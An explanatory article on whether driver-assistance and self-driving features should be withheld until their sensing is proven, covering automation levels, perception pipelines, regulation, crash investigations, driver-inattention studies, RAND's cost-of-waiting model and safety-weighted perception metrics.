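# Withholding self-driving features until their sensing is shown to be reliable

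## Driver assistance, self-driving and the decision to release a feature

Driver-assistance and self-driving features use sensors and software to do some or all of the driving. They range from cruise control that keeps a gap to the car in front, through systems that steer and brake while a human watches, to taxis with nobody at the wheel. Many arrive or change by software update, so a carmaker can sell the hardware first and switch the feature on later, or switch it on only for some roads.

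Some people think a driver-assistance or self-driving feature should stay off until its maker has shown that the car senses its surroundings reliably. *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US lawmakers, reports that safety groups generally want more testing and stricter evaluation before release, while the car and technology industries expect these features to make driving safer in the near term. It also notes that researchers and companies have not agreed on how to measure the safety of the more advanced features.

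### Levels of automation

Regulators and companies mostly describe these features with the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, is a standards body for engineers.

| Level | What the feature does | Who watches the road | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | The driver | Blind spot warning |
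| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | The driver | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | The driver, constantly | Lane centring plus adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Drives under stated conditions | The system, but a human must take over on request | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | Drives under stated conditions | The system | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | The system | None on sale |

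For the question of release, the big step is from Level 2 to Level 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a one-page chart from a public education campaign, describes Levels 0 to 2 as "You are driving", even with your feet off the pedals and your hands off the wheel, and Levels 3 to 5 as "You are not driving", even in the driver's seat. *Levels of Automation*, from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), makes the same split. The driver is fully responsible at Level 2, must stay available at Level 3, and is only a passenger at Level 4. "Driver assistance" here means Level 2, and "automated driving system" means Levels 3 to 5.

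The levels describe roles that people do not always perform. SAE International points out that a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". So at Level 2 a human is supposed to catch every mistake the sensors make, but the Congressional Research Service lists studies in which drivers lost vigilance, failed to supervise the system or relied on it too much.

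An SAE level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can run a Level 2 feature on a country road and a Level 3 feature in a motorway jam. Automatic emergency braking intervenes only briefly, so SAE does not count it as driving automation. A carmaker can hold back a lane-centring feature and still leave emergency braking on.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Level 2 systems reached the market in the mid-2010s and Level 3 systems in 2021. As of March 2026, Level 4 systems were running in limited deployments, such as taxi services in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and a few other US cities, and nobody had deployed Level 5.

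A feature's brand name is a poor guide to its level of automation. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 feature. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla from an investigation into crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA quotes a company post calling the feature "effectively point-to-point autonomous transport in your own car" and small print on Tesla's website stating that it does "not make the vehicle autonomous". The official SAE levels do not fully solve the problem either. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels and found a gap between what the scale covers and what these groups understand and need from it, though they add that a clearly better scale is hard to devise.

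### From sensor to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (31 mph), or about 14 metres per second. Forty metres ahead, a pedestrian steps off the kerb and walks across at 1.4 metres per second. If neither changes speed, the car covers the distance in 2.9 seconds. By then the pedestrian has walked 4 metres and is in front of it. Under firm braking (7 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for a dry road), the car needs about 14 metres to stop. That leaves 26 metres, or 1.9 seconds, before the car must start braking.

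Most cars with driver-assistance or self-driving features use some mix of cameras, radar and lidar. A camera records the brightness and colour of light from each direction, and software has to infer distance from the image. Radar sends out radio waves and measures how far away an object is and how fast it is approaching or receding, but gives only a coarse outline of its shape. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional map of points, in darkness as well as in daylight.

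Perception software turns this data into an account of what is around the car and how it is moving. It starts with object detection, which finds objects such as pedestrians in the data from a single moment and gives each one a position and a label. The software can fail to report a pedestrian who is there, which is a missed detection, or report one where there is only a shadow, which is a false detection. A false detection may make the car brake hard for no reason with traffic behind it. Engineers can usually trade one error for the other by changing how confident the software must be before it reports an object, so a low rate of missed detections means little without the rate of false detections.

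The label matters because it helps predict an object's movement. A pedestrian will probably move within two seconds, while a lamppost will stay where it is. Detecting an object and labelling it are separate abilities with different ranges, since a sensor may register something ahead long before the software can tell what it is. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks separately for the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects. It also asks how accurately the system measures relative speed, and it wants each figure for clear conditions and for fog, smoke and glare.

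The software then tracks the pedestrian by linking detections from one moment to the next, so that it can treat them as the same person and work out a speed. This takes time because, at 20 camera frames a second, the pedestrian moves only 7 centimetres between frames, and the error in the estimated position at 40 metres may well be larger than that. Over ten frames the pedestrian moves 70 centimetres, which is enough to establish that they are walking and in which direction, but the car travels 7 metres in that half second.

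If the detection drops out partway, or the label flips from pedestrian to bicycle and the software starts a new track, the half-second starts again and the car covers another 7 of the 26 metres. Temporal consistency is the degree to which an object stays detected, with the same label and identity, from frame to frame. A system can score well on individual images and still have poor temporal consistency. A failure of this kind preceded the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

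Prediction software then extends the track into the future. At 1.4 metres per second, this pedestrian will be in the lane when the car arrives. Real systems usually compute several possible paths, since people stop, turn back or start to run. Planning software compares the car's options with those paths and selects braking, which the brakes carry out. Each stage depends on the output of the one before it, so the planning software cannot respond to a pedestrian whom the perception software never reported. A bad prediction or plan can also cause a crash, even when perception is perfect.

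Some developers train a single neural network to go from camera images to steering and braking, instead of using separate programs for these stages. The network still has to do the equivalent of every stage, but an outsider has fewer places to look for where it went wrong.

### Operating conditions

A feature below Level 5 is meant to work only in the road, speed, weather and light conditions its makers designed it for. Technical texts call these operating conditions its "operational design domain". Standardland's *ODD*, a glossary entry, gives two examples. One is a feature for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather and with good lane markings. The other is a driverless vehicle that stays inside a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

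Speed alone can make a feature ready for one set of conditions and unready for another. With one second before the brakes engage and the same firm braking as before, a car stops in about 20 metres from 25 mph but needs almost 90 metres from 65 mph. Perception that reliably detects a person at 50 metres is therefore more than enough at 25 mph and far from enough at 65 mph, even with the same hardware and software.

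Weather, light and road layout have less clear-cut effects. The Congressional Research Service cites studies in which Level 2 systems and vehicle sensors had trouble with snow, work zones and worn or temporary road markings. In 2026, Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, Transport Topics (2026) reported.

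The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* says that a developer must show a feature is ready for a defined set of conditions by demonstrating that the vehicle drives safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control back to a human or by getting itself into a position of minimum risk. A developer who cannot demonstrate enough safety may have to restrict the conditions further. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes small, low-speed, local deployments that expand as the technology matures.

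### Where a release gate can sit

A release gate is a requirement that someone must show has been met before a feature is released to the public or expanded to new conditions. A gate can be put in three places.

The manufacturer can set its own requirements for releasing a feature. Every company does this in some form, since somebody has to decide that a version is good enough to ship. Where the law doesn't require permission, this may be the only check before release, and the company decides how strict it is.

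An authority can also withhold permission until it is satisfied. This is normal in Europe, and the United States now has a version of it for unusual vehicles. In mid-2026 NHTSA allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to commercially deploy a vehicle with no manual controls or mirrors, as the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, announced in *SAE ATS Keynote*. The exemption came with an "operational authorization" that sets specific operating conditions, which the agency can later widen or tighten. This is very close to requiring separate approval for each set of conditions. But Zoox needed an exemption because its vehicle departs from equipment rules written for human drivers. The same software would not have needed one in a car that had a steering wheel and met every existing federal standard.

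The last place to withhold a feature is inside the car. Features at Levels 3 and 4, in PAVE's wording, "will not operate unless all required conditions are met". Software checks the road, the speed and perhaps the weather, and blocks the feature if any of them is out of bounds. The chart has no such line for Level 2, where the driver is supposed to judge. An in-car check has the great advantage of responding minute by minute to actual conditions on the road. But to block a feature in fog, the car needs degradation detection, which means recognising that its sensors can no longer perceive well enough, and it usually relies on those same sensors to do so. If the car cannot recognise a condition, the check will not block the feature in it. NHTSA asks Tesla which reduced-visibility conditions its system cannot recognise.

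Whether an authority must approve a vehicle before sale depends mostly on where it is sold. In the European Union, authorities verify that a vehicle complies with the applicable standards before anyone may market it, a process called type approval, according to *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA (2016) states that it "does not issue type approval certifications". Both systems have standards for brakes and headlights, but the United States has none yet for automated driving. As Morrison explained in *Road Rules*, a speech of January 2026, a vehicle that meets the existing standards can go on public roads, and NHTSA can require a recall if the technology then proves unreasonably dangerous. Morrison considers this model "elegant and effective",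 according to Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability*. Type approval is only as demanding as the rule behind it, and Morrison argued in *National AV Safety Forum*, a speech of March 2026, that no government has written truly objective performance requirements for automated driving. A draft United Nations regulation relies less on pass/fail tests than on monitoring in service and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use), according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of the 30 July notification (United Nations, 2026).

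### The claim in two forms

"Don't release it until the sensing works" can mean two quite different things.

Under the weak form, a feature may run only in operating conditions where someone has shown that the vehicle's perception meets the sensing standard (the stated level of performance that the gate requires).

The strong form of this proposal is that a feature should stay off everywhere until someone has shown that the vehicle's perception is reliable in all the conditions in which people drive.

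The strong form requires every feature to have the perception of a Level 5 vehicle. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, a summary of an international standard on operating conditions, defines Level 5 as the only level with unlimited operating conditions. Since nobody has deployed Level 5, a regulator who applied the strong form today would presumably have to switch off every driverless taxi and the lane centring in millions of ordinary cars. The weak form is much nearer to the York approach, and would let a taxi service run on dry city streets while its freeway or snow driving was still withheld.

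The two forms can be similar in practice. Suppose a feature's perception has been proven in clear air but not in fog. The weak form permits the feature on clear days, but only if something reliably turns it off when fog arrives. If the car cannot recognise fog, and no human or remote operator can be trusted to step in, the feature has to stay off wherever fog might form during a trip. On many roads, for much of the year, that means keeping it off altogether.

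## Whether to wait: the arguments for and against

Withholding a self-driving feature leads to deaths if the feature would have prevented fatal crashes, so supporters of waiting have to identify a harm that waiting would avoid. They identify several, which people often treat as one. Some of their arguments apply mainly to driverless cars, and one applies almost entirely to features that a human supervises.

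### Later stages cannot repair a missed detection

If a driving system's perception misses an object, none of its later stages can respond to that object. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, has documented this problem. Its report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars at night in early 2024, at about 75 mph in San Antonio and 72 mph in Philadelphia. Both Mach-Es were running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 feature. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered before impact.

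In the Philadelphia crash, the forward camera system detected no threat. The software that combines camera and radar data registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, when the Ford was about 13 metres away, but with too little confidence to brake. Radar also picks up bridges and overpasses, so carmakers may program their cars not to brake hard for a stationary object that only radar has detected. Ford said it did not expect this generation of sensors to recognise a stationary vehicle as a hazard at highway speed at night.

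The argument is correct, but it doesn't establish how good perception has to be, and it applies to human eyes too. A missed object also doesn't have to cause a crash if someone or something else detects it in time. At Level 2 that is the driver's job, which is how Ford could sell a feature with this known gap. A driverless car has no driver to do this, so the argument is much stronger there. Even then, driving more slowly can sometimes be an alternative to waiting. The NTSB concluded that if the Philadelphia car had been traveling at the work zone's 45 mph limit, its collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

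### Other road users never agreed to the risk

All three people who died in these crashes were drivers of other cars. The Ford drivers had minor injuries. A buyer can weigh the convenience of hands-free driving against its dangers, but people in other cars get none of the convenience and have no say in the decision.

Nobody asks pedestrians to consent to the risk from human drivers either. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, and so was the driver of the stationary Honda in San Antonio. Societies let road users put each other at some risk, and decide collectively how much through driving tests and drink-driving laws. Getting consent from every pedestrian is impossible, so the realistic demand is for a similar public decision about self-driving features.

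Local politicians in San Francisco complain that they have no power to make companies wait. KQED, the local public broadcaster, reported that after a Waymo taxi killed a neighbourhood cat, city supervisor Jackie Fielder drew attention to local governments' lack of control over how companies deploy self-driving cars.

The objection about consent is therefore more about who decides than when. It would still apply to a company that put cars with excellent perception on the road without asking anyone, but would be much weaker if a legislature had knowingly approved even a mediocre system. The objection does support requiring separate figures for people outside the car, since a feature could reduce total deaths while shifting some of the remaining ones from occupants to pedestrians. It is probably stronger against driverless cars, because a supervised car still has a licensed driver who is legally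 responsible.

### One fault, repeated across a fleet

A software fault is in every car that runs the same version, whereas a careless driver endangers only one stretch of road at a time. Suppose a fault causes one serious crash per 10 million miles. A hundred test cars that together drive a million miles a year would probably never reveal it. In a million customers' cars, each driven 10,000 miles a year, the same fault would cause about a thousand crashes a year.

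Human drivers who made the same number of mistakes independently would cause just as many crashes, but a fault shared by self-driving cars can affect many of them at once, for example when fog comes down or the power fails. KQED reported that a large blackout in December 2025 left several Waymo taxis stranded in San Francisco, and that first responders told a hearing the following March that the cars can seriously hinder emergency services by blocking streets. Sensors alone do not prevent such faults. The engineer Philip Koopman made this point to the city's transport authority in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues* (2023), which contrasted an assurance that a robotaxi with lidar, cameras and radar "would never rear-end a city bus" with the software defects that appeared after deployment.

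A fix spreads through the fleet just as a fault does, and nobody can correct human drivers as quickly. *Safety officials want to know why Tesla didn't issue a recall* (Morris, 2021) reported that in September 2021 Tesla sent its cars an update that improved their recognition of parked emergency vehicles. But the maker has to find out about the fault first. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when investigators asked about it.

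This is a good argument against releasing a feature to everybody at once, but a much weaker one against releasing it at all. Ten thousand cars with the hypothetical fault would have about ten crashes in a year, probably enough for an attentive company to notice the fault. Supervised features, such as lane centring, are in more cars than unsupervised ones. According to the NTSB, 54% of 2023-model vehicles from a group of large carmakers had lane centring.

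### Drivers who stop watching

The San Antonio driver was barely supervising his car. In the five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road for a total of one second, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and otherwise looked at the infotainment screen. In the last 30 seconds, he looked away for 14 to 20 seconds and got two alerts. The monitoring software still classed him as attentive because every glance at the road, however short, reset its timer.

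The Philadelphia driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated this position, the software classified looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen. Automation was only one factor in the crash. The NTSB listed the probable cause as alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis, together with distraction and overreliance on the system. It listed speeding as a contributing factor.

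Studies that put cameras in ordinary people's cars give a better idea than two crashes can of how common such inattention is. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people with no experience of partial automation, who each had a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, and triggered 3,858 reminders to pay attention.

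Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of mild first-stage reminders rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles. The rate of escalated reminders, which add sounds and can end with the car slowing and locking the driver out of Autopilot, fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. In the seconds around a mild reminder, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the warnings became unpleasant.

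The study had a small sample of 14 people, 12 of them men, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The car measured force on the steering wheel instead of gaze, and in about half of the mild reminders the driver already had a hand on the wheel, so a reminder is a rough sign of inattention. The study also included no manual driving for comparison.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues do make that comparison in *Rinse and repeat* (2024; published in a journal in 2025). They lent 29 people in the Boston area a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, for four weeks each. They then coded about 139 hours of highway video for activities that occupy both eyes and hands, such as handling a phone or eating. The table gives the share of driving time spent on these activities.

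| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 people) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 people) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 people) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

At first, groups A and B did less of this with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the end they did more. Group C, who drove after two software updates and whose training stressed the system's benefits, spent about a third of their time on other things from the start. Group B's increase should be read with caution because it is based on about 36 minutes of driving, as the last column shows. In weeks 3 and 4, the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving was statistically significant only in group B. The data is from 2016 to 2019, so the systems were much older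 than those on sale now.

Recent laboratory work supports the same conclusion, though less directly. In the simulator experiment in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people looked at the speedometer about three times as often when driving manually as when the automation drove. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) cites studies in which hands-off Level 2 driving scattered drivers' gaze and reduced their glances at safety-critical areas. Looking ahead may not be enough either. In an experiment in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, automatic steering made drivers look further ahead, yet they drove less steadily after taking over.

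On the other side, the AAA Foundation (2023), a road-safety charity, found that Level 2 driving raised drivers' workload compared with driving without automation, and suggested that drivers may pay more attention to the road when using it. After six to eight weeks of practice, the effect had changed by amounts that varied with the kind of road. This fits groups A and B: people watch a new system carefully, then get used to it.

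Better perception could make supervision worse if drivers relax as the system improves. The NTSB cites a 2025 study in which drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a later system, which steered for longer without interruption, than with an earlier one from the same maker. As an invented example, suppose a poor system misses a hazard every 1,000 miles and its nervous driver fails to catch one in a thousand of those misses. That makes one uncaught hazard per million miles. A better system misses a hazard every 10,000 miles, but its relaxed driver fails to catch one in fifty, which makes one uncaught hazard per 500,000 miles. The rate of uncaught hazards doubles even though the system misses a tenth as many, so a sensing standard alone can't settle whether to release a Level 2 feature.

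Better monitoring and different steering might help keep drivers engaged. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, tested 14 systems and found that none met all its requirements for monitoring the driver (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*). In an IIHS survey, owners whose cars let them make small steering corrections without switching the system off were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel (*Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*). The survey is weaker evidence than video because it records what people say they would do.

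The argument that human supervisors may not pay attention applies to self-driving taxis only while a company is still testing them with a safety operator on board. The operator in the fatal Tempe crash, for example, was not watching the road.

### Homendy's demand to Tesla

In September 2021 Tesla was preparing the kind of release that these arguments concern. In October 2020 it had given a small group of customers a feature for steering on city streets. Hetzner (2021) reported in *Musk aims to roll out full self-driving to Tesla owners this month* that all US owners might soon get it, despite mounting pressure from the federal safety regulator. According to Gizmodo, owners would press a button to request the software, and Tesla would grant access if they drove well for seven days, as measured by its insurance calculator.

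Jennifer Homendy, the new head of the NTSB, told the *Wall Street Journal* that "basic safety issues have to be addressed" before Tesla expands Full Self-Driving to "other city streets and other areas", as Quartz also reported. She called the feature's name "misleading and irresponsible", according to Hypebeast's *U.S. Safety Official Calls on Tesla To Fix 'Basic Safety Issues'*.

This was a demand that a condition be met before expansion, which is close to the weak form of the claim. It also covered more than sensors. After a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB had asked carmakers to stop Level 2 systems from working in conditions they were not designed for, and to find a better way to check drivers' attention than measuring force on the steering wheel. Tesla's seven-day check did not really address this. Mueller's drivers had their hands off the wheel far more in week four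 than in week one, so a week of careful driving is poor evidence of how somebody will supervise a car later.

In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Homendy told the NTSB's meeting on the Ford crashes that she uses adaptive cruise control in her Subaru but avoids lane centring because "I will get distracted".

### The case for early release

Human drivers also fail to see things. Homendy quoted an early estimate that 39,345 people died on US roads in 2024, and named impairment, speeding and distraction as the biggest contributors. In both Ford crashes, the driver of the car in front noticed the stationary vehicle just in time to swerve. The driver in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers.

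If a feature would prevent some traffic deaths, delaying it also leads to deaths, though nobody can identify the victims. Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, argued against waiting in a 2016 speech that RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes: "We can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect."

The case against waiting is strongest for features that step in briefly and otherwise leave the driving to the driver. Homendy cited research in which rear-end crashes fell by 50% in cars with both collision warning and automatic emergency braking. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023, which found that the benefits grew as Mazda combined and improved such features. Buyers of the early versions were presumably better off than if Mazda had waited for the later ones.

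IIHS (2024) found little evidence that lane centring and other Level 2 features prevent crashes, and its president, David Harkey, compared them to power windows and heated seats. The clearest data comes from Nissans and BMWs of model years 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. Weak evidence of a benefit also doesn't show that the features cause harm. Still, if a feature doesn't make anyone safer, withholding it deprives drivers only of convenience.

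Supporters of early release also argue that some situations are so rare that cars will meet them only in wide use. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), a press release from the US research institute RAND, notes that driving enough miles to prove safety before deployment would take decades or longer. This is a serious point, but a company can record many rare situations while customers drive themselves, without giving the new software control. With a Level 2 feature, learning from customers also means relying on them to catch the system's mistakes in rare moments when they are least likely to be watching.

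### RAND's model of the cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, is the best-known attempt to quantify the effects of delay. It compares three policies for releasing highly automated vehicles, which do the driving themselves. The permissive policy, Improve10, allows sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The strict policies, Improve75 and Improve90, delay sales until the cars are 75% and 90% safer, respectively.

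In RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios because nobody knew how soon the cars would reach each level, how fast people would adopt them or how fast they would improve. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* gives results for 15 and 30 years. In the short term, Improve10 saved more lives in nearly all conditions. In the long term, deaths under the strict policies were at best comparable to those under Improve10, and in some cases waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

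A simplified version of the arithmetic shows why. Let D be the number of road deaths in a year if humans did all the driving, s the share of miles that automated cars drive, and r the automated cars' death rate divided by the human rate. Then:

Lives saved in that year = D × s × (1 − r)

In a year with 40,000 road deaths, if self-driving cars drive 10% of miles and are 10% safer (r = 0.9), early release saves 400 lives. A strict policy saves none until r has fallen to 0.25 or 0.1, and hardly anyone owns such a car at that point. It catches up only if the cars improve faster while they are off the market, or if the public buys them much faster once they are nearly perfect. AZPM's *Waiting for Perfect Self-Driving Cars Could Cost Lives* (2017) explained that RAND expected earlier release to speed up improvement, because the technology gets better with experience.

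The result depends on r being below 1 on the day of release. If the cars are 20% more dangerous than humans (r = 1.2), the same 10% share of miles leads to 800 additional deaths a year. Later improvement might save enough lives to make up for this, but early release would no longer save lives from the start. Kalra and Groves were arguing against waiting for near-perfection, and even their permissive policy requires the cars to be safer than human drivers before release.

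The assumption looks sound for Waymo's existing service, because its driverless cars have crash rates 68% lower than human drivers', according to the IIHS. Delaying that service would therefore do real harm. For a Level 2 feature, r has to describe the car and its supervisor together, and the IIHS research on older systems suggests a value near 1. With that value, the formula gives almost no lives saved, however early the release.

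### When nobody knows how safe the feature is

A new feature usually has no crash record, so whoever decides whether to release it has to guess at r. Suppose the evidence gives a 70% chance that the feature is 10% safer than human drivers and a 30% chance that it is 50% more dangerous. The feature is probably safer, but the expected number of deaths on the miles it drives still rises by 8% (0.3 × 50% − 0.7 × 10%). The RAND model cannot provide those probabilities because it takes the cars' safety at release as an input.

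A limited release changes the risk because the company can stop if things go badly. But the company has to know that they are, and deaths are too rare to show this quickly. Koopman estimated that proving safety would take more than 100 million miles of driving, at a time when companies in San Francisco had each driven about 5 million. A 10% advantage is also much harder to confirm than a 90% one, since chance can easily hide a small difference between two counts of rare events. The permissive policy may therefore be harder to verify, even though its standard sounds easier to meet.

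The best reason to test perception before release is probably that the data can be collected without anyone dying. A developer can measure on a closed track how often the car misses a stationary vehicle at night. The results can make release clearly unwise, but even good results don't prove that r is below 1.

### What each side would accept as evidence

For a supervised feature, both sides could learn most by comparing crash rates in otherwise identical cars, some with lane centring and some with only warnings and emergency braking. If lane centring clearly reduced crashes, including those involving people outside the car, most of the case for waiting would be gone. Supporters of early release should be persuaded to pull the feature back if crashes increased. People worried about inattention would also want video from well beyond the first month of use, showing that drivers notice the hazards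 the system misses. Homendy wants the government to set minimum performance standards, test the technology and put the ratings on the window sticker.

Driverless cars are most naturally compared with human drivers on the same roads, at the same times and in the same weather. Kalra's position requires only that the cars be safer than those drivers. Koopman would want far more miles of driving before calling them safer. A lower crash rate on dry city streets would not convince a cautious regulator that the cars are also safer in fog on a freeway.

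The two sides disagree about what to do before there are figures on how reliable the sensing is. People who favour waiting put the burden of proof on the company, while supporters of early release point to the people who die in ordinary crashes in the meantime. Both could accept a test of the car's sensing in the conditions where it will drive, if they can agree on a pass mark short of perfection.

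## Setting the sensing standard and the amount of evidence

A sensing standard has to come from the driving task: the car must recognise whatever is in its way while it still has room to stop. If it travels at speed v, needs t seconds before the brakes engage and then slows at a steady rate a, its stopping distance is

d = v t + v²/(2a)

Here v t is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average of half the initial speed, which gives v²/(2a). At 29 metres per second (about 65 mph), with a delay of half a second and firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, the car covers 14.5 metres before braking and 60 metres while braking, or about 75 metres in total. If a human has to take over and needs 2.5 seconds, the car covers 72.5 metres before braking and the total rises to about 133 metres.

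The Ford in the Philadelphia crash was travelling at 72 mph. At that speed, the same formula (with the half-second delay) gives 90 metres, about seven times the distance at which the Ford's software registered the stopped car.

### A required range for each kind of object

The full stopping distance applies to stationary objects in the lane. For other objects, the required range depends on how fast the gap is closing and whether they could move into the car's path. The table uses 65 mph, a half-second delay and the same firm braking, except on the wet road.

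| What is ahead | Required range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car or debris, dry road | 75 m | The car has to stop completely |
| Stopped car, wet road | 135 m | Assumes half the braking force |
| Truck at a steady 45 mph | 10 m | The car only has to lose 20 mph |
| Car that brakes equally hard | 15 m | Only the delay matters |
| Wrong-way car at 65 mph that brakes in the same way | 150 m | Both cars need room to stop |
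| Person walking towards the lane | 75 m ahead, up to 3.6 m to the side | They can walk 3.6 m before the car arrives |

A system can easily pass with moving traffic and fail badly with stopped cars, so a single advertised "detection range" is of little use. The label matters most in the last row, because a car should brake for a large solid object in its lane whatever it is.

The required sensing range also depends heavily on the assumed delay. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use 0.3 seconds from sensor to brake. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) uses a full second, of which classifying and tracking a new road user may take 0.4 seconds or less. At 65 mph, using the longer delay increases the required range for a stopped car from 69 to 89 metres.

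At least one set of rules already contains such a standard. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's input. It requires a forward detection range of at least 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h, 90 metres for 100 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h, assuming braking of 5 metres per second squared. Above 60 km/h, these figures leave about half a second for the delay. For 65 mph, the table and the formula with the gentler braking both work out at 99 metres.

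The regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target and generate a control signal, after allowing for sensor ageing. This is a good definition because a faint trace at 150 metres doesn't count unless the car can act on it. But the regulation doesn't put a number on "reliably", and choosing that number is most of the difficulty.

A car's sensors can't detect a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle, however long their range. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* considers an automated car passing a large recreational vehicle parked beside a 50 km/h street. To be sure of stopping for anyone who might walk out from behind it, the car would have to slow to less than 1 metre per second for a short distance. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, discusses a similar street and points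 out that no human drives that slowly, because society accepts some risk to keep traffic moving. A sensing standard can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

The car also has to keep recognising the object after the first detection, since a run of missed frames can use up the margin. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph, with a stopping distance of about 26 metres on a dry road. To pass, five image-recognition models had to reach an average confidence of 0.75 before the car came within that distance, and then stay above that level, because the car could release the brakes if confidence collapsed halfway.

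According to the paper, 0.75 suits its scenario and is not a universal safety benchmark. An average over five models is also a lenient test of each one, because four models at 0.94 and one that detects nothing would still pass.

### Why average accuracy is a poor pass mark

Developers usually compare detection software by its average precision on a public set of labelled recordings. Precision is the share of reported objects that really exist, and recall is the share of real objects that the software reports. Average precision combines the two over a range of confidence settings, and benchmarks average it over types of object. Kaul and colleagues note that under this kind of scoring, missing a parked car 50 metres away in another lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

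Safety-weighted metrics try to correct this. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025) propose one in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, a 2020 conference paper that appeared online again in December 2025. Their score starts with detection and tracking accuracy, then adjusts it for relevance and time.

For relevance, they predict where every road user will be during the car's braking time, plus 10%. If the software has missed someone who would come too close, they multiply the score by a factor that depends on the likely harm: 0.9 for almost none, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death. For time, they measure how long an object has been in the safety-critical area before the software reports it. A delay of a tenth of a second doesn't affect the score. Longer delays lower it, and it reaches zero when the delay equals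 the car's braking time.

In one street scene, with speeds raised to create a collision course, the software detected five objects, missed four and reported none that weren't there. Precision was 100% and recall 56%, but the safety score was 0 because one of the missed road users was a cyclist the car might have killed. The safety score can also rank software differently from average precision. On real street recordings, the detector Faster-RCNN had a higher average precision than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48).

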